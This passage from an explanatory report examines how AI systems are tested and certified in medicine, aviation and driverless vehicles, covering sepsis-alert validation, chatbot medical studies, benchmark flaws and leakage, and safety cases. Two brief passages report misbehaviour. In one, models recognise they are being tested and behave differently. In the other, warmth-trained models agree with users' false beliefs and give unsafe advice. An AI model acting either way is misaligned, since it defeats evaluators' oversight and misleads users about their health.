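A change in *prevalence*, the share of people who have the condition a system looks for, can make the system's alarms much less trustworthy without changing its overall accuracy. For example, a diagnostic tool might have 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of people with a disease) and 90% specificity (it clears 90% of people without it). The developer tests it in a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, and then sells it for screening in a population where 2% do.

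| Per 1,000 people | Clinic (20% prevalence) | Screening (2% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Total errors, including missed cases | 100 | 100 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 69% | 16% |

The tool makes 100 errors per 1,000 people in both places, so the developer can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy in either. But while a positive result in the clinic is probably right, screening produces more than five false alarms for each correct one, and staff there may well start ignoring the alarms.

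This calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but both can change from one hospital to another because the patients differ in more than the share who are ill. The best-documented case is a warning system for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals want to detect sepsis quickly because early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

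*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, covering 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5, and Epic had reported substantially better performance.

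At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Doctors had usually already noticed the sepsis in patients the model correctly flagged. Only 183 of these patients had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 patients with an alert.

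Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers accepted, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic to mean much to a hospital. The model also took antibiotic prescriptions as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion while giving the doctor little warning.

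*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the model's first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Because results varied so widely, a validation at one hospital is weak evidence of how well the model will work at another.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original regression formula with a more flexible method based on decision trees, addressed the earlier criticisms, and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems that had done this tuning, with the old version running in the background for comparison.

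The new version did better at all four systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the results were in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Most alarms were still false, though. With the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases studied, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, up from 7% to 14%. If alerts are counted instead of patients, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 of them to find one case that developed within the next twelve hours.

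Prevalence explains only part of the variation. Alarms were right 20% of the time at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where sepsis was rarest, and 13% of the time at Michigan, where it was more than twice as common. Prevalence alone would have made Cleveland's alarms the least reliable, but specificity was 96% there and 83% at Michigan. Wong, Currey and colleagues suspect that the model is better at recognising infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop during a long and complicated stay. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected, or get too many alerts to handle.

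### What people do with a correct answer

Unlike a sepsis model, which receives its inputs automatically, a chatbot depends on what its user types and how they act on the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could be relevant. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such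 as the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a chatbot chose the right response about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

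The transcripts suggest where the correct answers were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, well below their score when tested alone, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

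Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The participants were also acting out a scenario, without the fear or physical symptoms of a real illness. The models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. One that prompted users for missing symptoms might close much of the gap. Bean, Payne and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit.

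The researchers' warning about exam scores applies whatever the age of the models. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions as the users' scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Professionals have similar difficulties. In an earlier study cited in the paper, radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. Bengio and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how well a person and the model perform together.

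### Hazards missing from the requirements

Like the shuttle that overtakes stopped buses, the second version of the sepsis model can meet its requirements and still leave people in danger. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. This is sensible, and the model conforms to it, but some patients already meet the definition of sepsis within that hour. Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude these patients, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining patients. If the excluded cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. To discover this, a hospital would have to check how many of its septic patients the specification covers, as well as whether the model meets it.

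A chatbot's requirements may omit a side effect that nobody thought to forbid. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly changed, so a developer who required only friendliness and steady benchmark scores would have found both requirements met.

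### Benchmarks that measure the wrong thing

Even when a requirement covers the right hazard, it needs a test that measures that hazard. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to represent. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and just over half offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its name suggested.

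Nearly half of the definitions that the papers gave were contested. The reviewers' examples include "harmlessness", which a safety regulator might particularly want to measure. A subtler fault can arise when a benchmark borrows questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score will not show how well the model handles awkward ones. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough, but the figure for realistic tasks was below 10% and would still be low even if it were off by a wide margin.

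A faulty benchmark can also make a system look worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified gives models real software problems and checks their code with automated tests. It was a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI, its publisher, stopped recommending it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had examined the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. That is about one problem in six across the whole benchmark. Other coding tests overstate models' ability. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent's code worked but still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

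### Questions the model has already seen

OpenAI's other complaint about SWE-bench Verified was that models had trained on the solutions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Developers gather training text from the web, which includes copies of the benchmarks as well as blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions. Similar questions also get into fine-tuning data, and some developers deliberately add benchmark questions to climb the rankings. Filters that search for matching wording miss paraphrases and translations.

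Memorising test questions raises a model's score by an amount that is easy to estimate. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy a, its score is c + (1 − c)a. For example, a model that answers 60% of new questions correctly and has memorised 30% of the test will score 72%.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a paper from November, provides direct evidence that this happens. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models (models before fine-tuning) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This correction can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. In the example above, it would reduce the score to 42%, whereas excluding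 the leaked questions would give the true 60%. The correction may also miss leaks, because it covers only questions that a model can be made to reproduce. Outside testers can rarely check the training data directly, since most developers, according to Bengio and colleagues, neither track nor disclose this kind of contamination.

New and secret questions solve this problem but not the others. They also don't help if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common.

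### How far more realistic testing narrows the gap

Testers can get closer to real use by validating a system at outside sites, simulating its users, or running a limited pilot. All three help, but how much they help varies a good deal.

External validation exposed an inflated claim about the sepsis model, and after Epic revised the model, its new figures held up at hospitals outside the company. But all four health systems had tuned the revised model locally, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the tuning rather than the new design. The researchers also did not measure whether fewer patients died. Both studies came late. The Michigan study appeared three years after the first version's release, and the four-system study appeared four years after the second's. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were already using the second version, and more than a hundred organisations still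 used the first.

A hospital can avoid some of this delay with a silent pilot, in which the model scores real patients but staff do not see the results. This also prevents the alerts from affecting the measurement. Once staff see alerts, they may order more cultures and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues used those orders to identify suspected infections, so an alert could lead to orders that caused it to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, so the distortion was probably small. However, measuring how staff respond to the alerts requires a live pilot.

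Simulated users cost less. In CRAFT-MD, a test described by Harvard Medical School, four language models that had performed impressively on standardised medical exams did much less well in conversations designed to resemble real consultations. So simulation can reveal a gap that exams do not. Bean, Payne and colleagues checked whether it also measures the size of the gap correctly, by repeating their experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the models alone, a little over half of the drop seen with real participants. A developer could use such a simulation to learn that there is a problem, but not to identify which scenarios people would find difficult. The simulated patients' scores for naming conditions were unrelated to those of real participants, and their scores for choosing a response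 were only weakly related. Simulated patients were also too uniform, with nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong on most scenarios.

Human testers may do better. Hippocratic AI ran the largest exercise of this kind, on a telephone assistant that it sells. The assistant handles patient education, follow-up and administration but does not diagnose. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, 2025) reports that 6,234 American nurses and doctors made 307,038 calls to it. Over four versions, the share of correct medical advice rose from about 80% to 99.38%, and advice that could cause severe harm fell to 0.00%. Bengio and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in "real interactions". But Hippocratic AI describes the calls as tests made by clinicians it had hired,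 so they are better evidence for what realistic testing can find and fix than for what happens with patients, who know less medicine than a nurse and may describe their symptoms less clearly.

Finding no severe harm also does not rule out rare severe errors. Even if all 307,038 calls had used the latest version and none had gone badly wrong, the zero-failure bound would still allow up to about one severe error in 100,000 calls. The company had already made 1.85 million calls to patients with earlier versions. At that rate, another 1.85 million calls could include 18 severe errors.

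Live use still turns up problems after testing on this scale. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, another industry paper, from March 2026, draws on more than 500,000 test calls by clinicians and 115 million live interactions with patients. It reports that live calls with patients who answered indirectly or switched languages partway through revealed kinds of failure that curated test data had missed. A pilot can catch the common failures before full release, but finding rarer ones takes more calls than any pilot is likely to include, which is one reason regulators also ask for monitoring after approval.

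## Certifying learned software in aircraft

No feasible amount of testing can show that flight software fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, so aviation regulators also examine how engineers developed it. This approach, called *design assurance*, suits software that people write line by line, but a neural network gets most of its behaviour from data. Regulators in Europe and the United States are still deciding what evidence to accept for such networks.

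### From hazards to code

Certification begins with the aircraft. Engineers list what the aircraft must do, work out how each function could fail, and classify each failure by its effect. As Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, explain, a safety engineer then gives each failure a maximum probability per flight hour, which the design has to meet. The severity also determines a *development assurance level*, from A to E, which sets how much evidence the software's developers must produce. For large aeroplanes, the usual scheme is:

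| Worst effect of a failure | Maximum probability per flight hour | Level | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | No coverage requirement |
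| No safety effect | No limit | E | No coverage requirement |

Luettig and colleagues apply this scheme to ADIMA, their experimental system that uses a neural network to identify which lamp or other device is plugged into an aircraft's computer. Getting a lamp's colour wrong has no safety effect, but mistaking another device for a lamp could start a fire, which they class as catastrophic. Detecting nothing is harmless in cabin lighting, because the emergency lights still work, but hazardous in emergency lighting. They therefore put cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A, although the network does the same job in both.

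DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets out what developers must do to earn each level. They break the system's requirements down into detailed ones for the software. They must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and at the higher levels they must also trace every piece of code back to a requirement. They write the tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If the tests never reach some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

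For example, a rule might sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its landing gear is up. At level C, one test that sets off the warning is enough, because it runs every statement. Level B adds a test in which the warning does not sound. Level A requires three tests: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down. Together these show that height and landing gear each affect whether the warning sounds.

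DO-178C does not assign software a probability of failure. Engineers who treat level A as good enough for a one-in-a-billion failure target rely on judgement and on aviation's excellent record. Povyakalo and Strigini objected to this inference from good practice to a tiny failure rate. But the record is long, and it comes from software that people specified and wrote as the standard assumes.

### Why code coverage means little for a neural network

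A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and repeats this layer by layer. The code for this may be only a few short loops, and almost any input runs all of it. A single picture can therefore achieve full statement coverage, even if the network cannot tell a runway from a motorway. How well the network performs depends on its weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement such as "find the runway from three kilometres away".

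Developers tend to use machine learning for tasks whose requirements they cannot fully specify, such as recognising a runway from the brightness of a million pixels. The training examples then become part of the specification, so a wrong label is in effect a wrong requirement. Luettig and colleagues conclude that current aerospace standards do not apply directly to machine learning, because data specify the behaviour, the models introduce uncertainty, and inspecting their internals reveals little.

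Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite research that made machine learning compatible with the conventional certification process up to level C for a few uses, including a system that reads runway signs. Level C requires only statement coverage, which a network achieves almost automatically. They write that standard verification methods are not enough at levels A and B.

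### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, proposed a framework called *learning assurance* to fill the gap, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. EASA has since developed the framework in a Concept Paper on machine learning. The paper's second issue, published in March 2024, gives applicants an early view of what EASA is likely to expect, but EASA says the document is not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

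Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to code in increasing detail, and the right side goes up through the tests that check each stage. EASA extends the V into a W for learned software. For example, a company building a camera system that finds the runway for a pilot on approach would spend the first half of the W preparing data, training a model and verifying it on the company's own computers. In the second half, it would install the model on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.

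The company first defines the operational domain by listing the runway widths and surfaces, distances, approach angles, light and weather in which the system must work, along with faults such as dirt on the lens. Combinations matter too, because low sun on a wet runway may be harder for the system than either condition alone.

The company then turns the domain into requirements for data, such as how many images of each condition it needs, how accurate the labels must be, and whether simulated images are acceptable. Before training, it has to show that the images cover the whole domain and represent it fairly. It also sets some images aside for testing. The company traces requirements to the data because nobody can trace them to individual weights.

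During training, the developers record the network's design, the training algorithm, the settings and the software versions so that somebody else could repeat the work. They choose the measures of success in advance so that they cannot pick whichever one favours the finished network.

Next they verify the trained model on images they did not use to build it. Average accuracy is not enough. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA also wants numerical bounds on how well performance will carry over to new data, tests against the requirements, and evidence that the model stays stable throughout the domain, including in rare combinations of conditions.

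After the model passes these tests, engineers often round its weights to fewer bits to fit it onto the aircraft's hardware, and the compiler may rearrange the arithmetic. Either change can reverse a borderline answer, so the company has to verify the installed version as well. The software and hardware that run it still need conventional assurance.

Finally, people who did not prepare the data or train the network check both. If a team mislabelled taxiways as runways in both the training and the test images, the network would score well by repeating the mistake.

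Luettig and colleagues took ADIMA through this process and met the key objectives, but they found that EASA gave little detail on how to satisfy them. They also found that many of EASA's objectives did not apply, because EASA had designed them for systems with human users. ADIMA identifies lamps when the computer starts up, so it has no user in the ordinary sense.

### What a generalisation bound guarantees

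A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a network can perform on new data than on the data its developers used to measure it, if both come from the same conditions. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality. For one network, chosen before anyone sees the data, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its measured rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of independent samples.

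Training breaks the condition that the network was chosen first. The algorithm searches a huge number of possible networks for one that does well on the training samples, so the winner may owe some of its score to luck. To allow for this, the bound must hold for every network that the algorithm could have chosen. If there are M of them, the probability that the data flatter *any* of them by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting that probability to δ and solving for ε gives

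ε = √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has 32,000 bits, so M is 2³²⁰⁰⁰ and ln M is about 22,181. With a million samples (n = 10⁶) and 99.9999% confidence (δ = 10⁻⁶), ln(1/δ) is about 13.8 and ε is about 0.105. If the network gets 1% of its training samples wrong, the bound guarantees only that it will get no more than about 11.5% of new ones wrong. Modern networks are much larger, and for a million weights the margin is 333 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

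Testing on fresh data makes the margin much smaller. If the developers finalize the network and then test it on a million samples not used in training, M is 1 and the margin drops to 0.26 percentage points, however many weights the network has. Comparing a thousand finished networks on the same samples raises the margin only to 0.32 points, as long as the developers do not use the results to build more networks.

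Neither margin is close to aviation's targets. At ten images a second, the runway camera would face the same limit as the emergency braking system, about 3 errors in 10¹⁴ images if every error counted as a catastrophic failure. The margin is roughly 100 billion times that limit for the fixed network and about 4 trillion times for the network chosen in training. A perfect score would narrow the gap, because the zero-failure bound is tighter than Hoeffding's. A million fresh samples without an error would put the error rate below 14 in a million at the same confidence, but that bound is still 500 million times the limit.

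This comparison holds the camera to too strict a standard, since one bad image need not cause an accident and the pilot can look out of the window. Researchers have derived tighter bounds for trained networks, but a million samples cannot establish a failure rate as low as a few in a hundred trillion without strong additional assumptions.

Bounds on error rates are more useful for systems that make few decisions. If ADIMA made one decision per flight hour and passed a million independent tests, a bound of 14 errors per million decisions would easily meet the target for minor failures but just miss the target for major failures.

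### Proving how a collision-avoidance network behaves

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a given range, including those no tester would think to try. Researchers have applied it most thoroughly to experimental networks for ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. ACAS Xa is meant to replace the current system on crewed aircraft, and ACAS Xu is for uncrewed ones.

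The engineers behind ACAS X calculated the right advice for a vast set of possible encounters and stored it in tables. According to Christensen and colleagues, the raw output takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and the horizontal table for ACAS Xu still exceeds two gigabytes after a 180-fold reduction. A current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in far less space.

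In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University built Reluplex, a program to prove properties of such networks. They examined 45 early ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 neurons in its hidden layers. Each of these neurons is "on" if its input is positive, in which case it passes the input on, and otherwise outputs zero. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can solve. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many to try one by one. Reluplex searches for an input that would violate the property in question, and considers a neuron's two states separately only when it has to. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds.

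Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the networks, and it proved six of them for every network on which they were checked, although Christensen and colleagues write that it proved ten. One of the six was that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder was directly ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. Other searches ran out of time, and some properties were false. For example, if the other aircraft is well separated vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or report no conflict. Reluplex found an encounter in which one network did neither. The unexpected turn was not necessarily dangerous, but ordinary testing could easily have missed it.

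The size of network that anyone can verify depends on how much they want to prove. Reluplex's running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Later programs trade some precision for speed, and in a 2022 competition they proved facts about an image classifier with 138 million weights, but those facts concerned only small changes to particular pictures, such as whether slightly altering a few pixels could change the answer. Proofs that cover a whole operational domain remain practical only for much smaller networks with few inputs. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for collision avoidance that found no existing tool was both complete and able to handle large networks.

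Their own solution, a *Safety Net*, pairs a network with a small table of corrections, so developers don't have to prove that the network is always right. They compare the network with the original table and store the right answer wherever the two differ. In flight, the system checks the corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none. An earlier version divided a simplified ACAS Xu problem into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification on each. The best networks agreed with the original table in about 95% of cases, and the corrections took up less than 200 kilobytes.

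Christensen and colleagues instead checked every point on a finer grid for two simplified systems. Their best networks got at least 97% of points right. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. The guarantee covers only the grid points, whereas the older method also covered the space between them. The real systems have up to 10,000 times as many states, so checking every state would take much more work.

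Safety Nets also need a complete table of correct answers, and nobody has one for a camera looking at runways. Even for ACAS X, showing that a network matches the table perfectly verifies the network but does not validate it, because the network will also reproduce any bad advice in the table.

### The rules in preparation

EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people, separately from how much damage a failure would do. In the scheme that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without a direct link to a user or a decision. Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the role has to be workable. For Level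 3, it suggests regulators ask who remains responsible for a decision. Learning assurance does not establish who is responsible, although its records would help an investigator reconstruct what happened.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and are aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the consultation closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules a final decision for 2027.

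A second proposal would adapt the general rules to particular fields, such as aircraft design, flight operations and air traffic control. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that it was due in 2026, and EASA planned the first consultation for the first quarter. In September, Ryan still described the proposal as forthcoming.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge). But EASA's rulemaking is still based on the second issue, which covers only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2.

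The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to gain experience with individual applicants before writing detailed guidance. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and favours starting with low-risk uses. Luettig and colleagues describe the Overarching Properties, an FAA-supported, flexible alternative to fixed checklists. An applicant has to argue that the defined behaviour is what people want, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The third property is hard to argue for a neural network, because nobody can identify which weights are "extra". Applying the approach to ADIMA helped Luettig and colleagues find several weaknesses in their own case.

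Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It will initially cover less critical uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), it follows the W-shaped process, builds on DO-178C, and should become a recognised way of complying with EASA's rules. Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming in August 2026.

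### Whether anyone has certified a learned component

As far as public records show, neither EASA nor the FAA had certified a learned component for a safety-critical function in a civil aircraft by early December 2026. In 2024 Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first European applications might come within twelve months, in runway-overrun warning systems and then in traffic detection.

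Such systems would mainly inform the crew. FOR-DEC AI, one of ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September 2026, would do the same by helping pilots organise information and compare options. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot still makes the decisions.

AI may reach aviation sooner through the tools engineers use on the ground. EASA's September paper suggests that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. An AI model could then draft flight software for a certified aircraft without going through learning assurance, because engineers would trace, test and measure the code as if a person had written it.

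## Safety cases for driverless vehicles

Aviation standards mostly specify which steps developers should take and which records they should keep. For driverless vehicles, regulators increasingly ask the manufacturer for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *The Open Safety Case Framework*, from the SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and tests, and an argument connecting the two. Someone other than the manufacturer must then judge whether the case is convincing.

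### A safety case for the shuttle

Suppose the company has changed the software of the driverless shuttle that used to pass stopped buses at normal speed. The shuttle now slows to 15 km/h beside any stopped vehicle, and the company wants permission to carry passengers. The top claim in its safety case might be that the shuttle is acceptably safe on the hospital loop, in daylight, without snow, at up to 30 km/h. No single test could establish that, so the company makes a separate claim about each hazard it has identified and supports each claim with evidence.

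| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steps out from behind a bus | The shuttle stops for anyone who appears at least 5 metres ahead | Braking calculation; 300 track runs with a dummy, no contact | Wet roads; people who appear closer than that |
| The brakes fail | A second circuit stops the shuttle | Failure analysis; tests with one circuit disabled | A fault that disables both circuits |
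| The shuttle stops somewhere dangerous | It never chooses to stop on the level crossing or across the ambulance entrance | 50,000 simulated stops | Whether the simulated faults resemble real ones |
| Snow starts during a run | The shuttle detects it and pulls in at the next stop | Tests with recorded images of snow | No snow fell during the road trials |

The calculation in the first row assumes the shuttle is moving at 15 km/h, or 4.2 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it travels 2.1 metres before braking and 2.2 metres while braking, or 4.3 metres in all. At 30 km/h it would need almost 13 metres. The track runs test the calculation, but 300 runs without contact only put an upper bound of about 1 in 100 on the failure rate under the conditions on the track.

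An assessor should then try to disprove the claim. If rain halves the braking force, the shuttle needs 6.4 metres to stop and the claim is false. The company could measure the tyres' grip in the wet, exclude rain from the operational domain, or lower the speed to 10 km/h in rain, which cuts the stopping distance to 3.3 metres. The best reason to write a safety case is that it prompts improvements like these to the evidence or the vehicle.

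Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the four claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. With forty claims at 99% each, it could be as high as 40%. A safety case may therefore give only weak support to its top claim even if every branch looks convincing.

Early automotive safety cases covered less than this. The 2019 guidelines from MISRA, a British motor-industry group, covered only the argument required by ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on faults in electronic systems. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) starts from personal transport as a service and covers the vehicle from development to decommissioning. A shuttle that drives past a bus too fast has no electronic fault, so the narrower kind of case could easily leave out that hazard.

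### How safety cases go wrong

The table above has no row for standing passengers. Braking hard enough to avoid hitting a pedestrian can throw standing passengers to the floor, as happened to the one who broke a wrist. The top claim could therefore be false even if every claim in the table is true, and an assessor who checks only what the company wrote would miss this gap.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot air duct. The engineers and officials who worked on the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years. The independent adviser approved work it should have rejected.

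A safety case can mislead even when the people who wrote it are honest. A shuttle company might report 300 test runs on a dry track and leave out twenty in the rain because it sincerely believes a sensor fault spoiled them. Leveson has argued that the task itself encourages this bias, because people asked by a regulator to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence, whereas a hazard analyst should look for ways to show that it is unsafe. An outside reviewer can correct the bias, but the manufacturer often chooses and pays the reviewer, and its engineers usually know the system much better than the reviewer does.

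UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is meant to deal with these weaknesses. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. To reduce the risk of overlooking hazards, the standard contains long lists of prompts, such as unusual road users, maintenance mistakes and misuse. The manufacturer has to address many of them or explain why they do not apply. It also attaches *safety performance indicators* to its claims. For the shuttle, one might be the number of near misses per 10,000 passes of a stopped bus. If the number exceeds its limit in service, a claim in the safety case is probably wrong, and the manufacturer has to find out why.

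The prompts work well against forgotten hazards but less well against new ones, because they are based on known problems. The indicators can reveal a hazard that nobody listed, but only once the vehicle is on the road. They also need to predict harm. A European Commission presentation, summarised by the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs (2026), reported a test of some indicators on driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.83. It is a separate question whether the same measures would give early warning about a driverless fleet.

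UL 4600 is least demanding about reviewers, requiring an independent assessment but not an assessor from an outside body. It also does not set an acceptable level of risk or a number of test miles. Its defenders see this flexibility as a strength because fixed tests would soon be out of date, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement.

### The UN rules of June 2026

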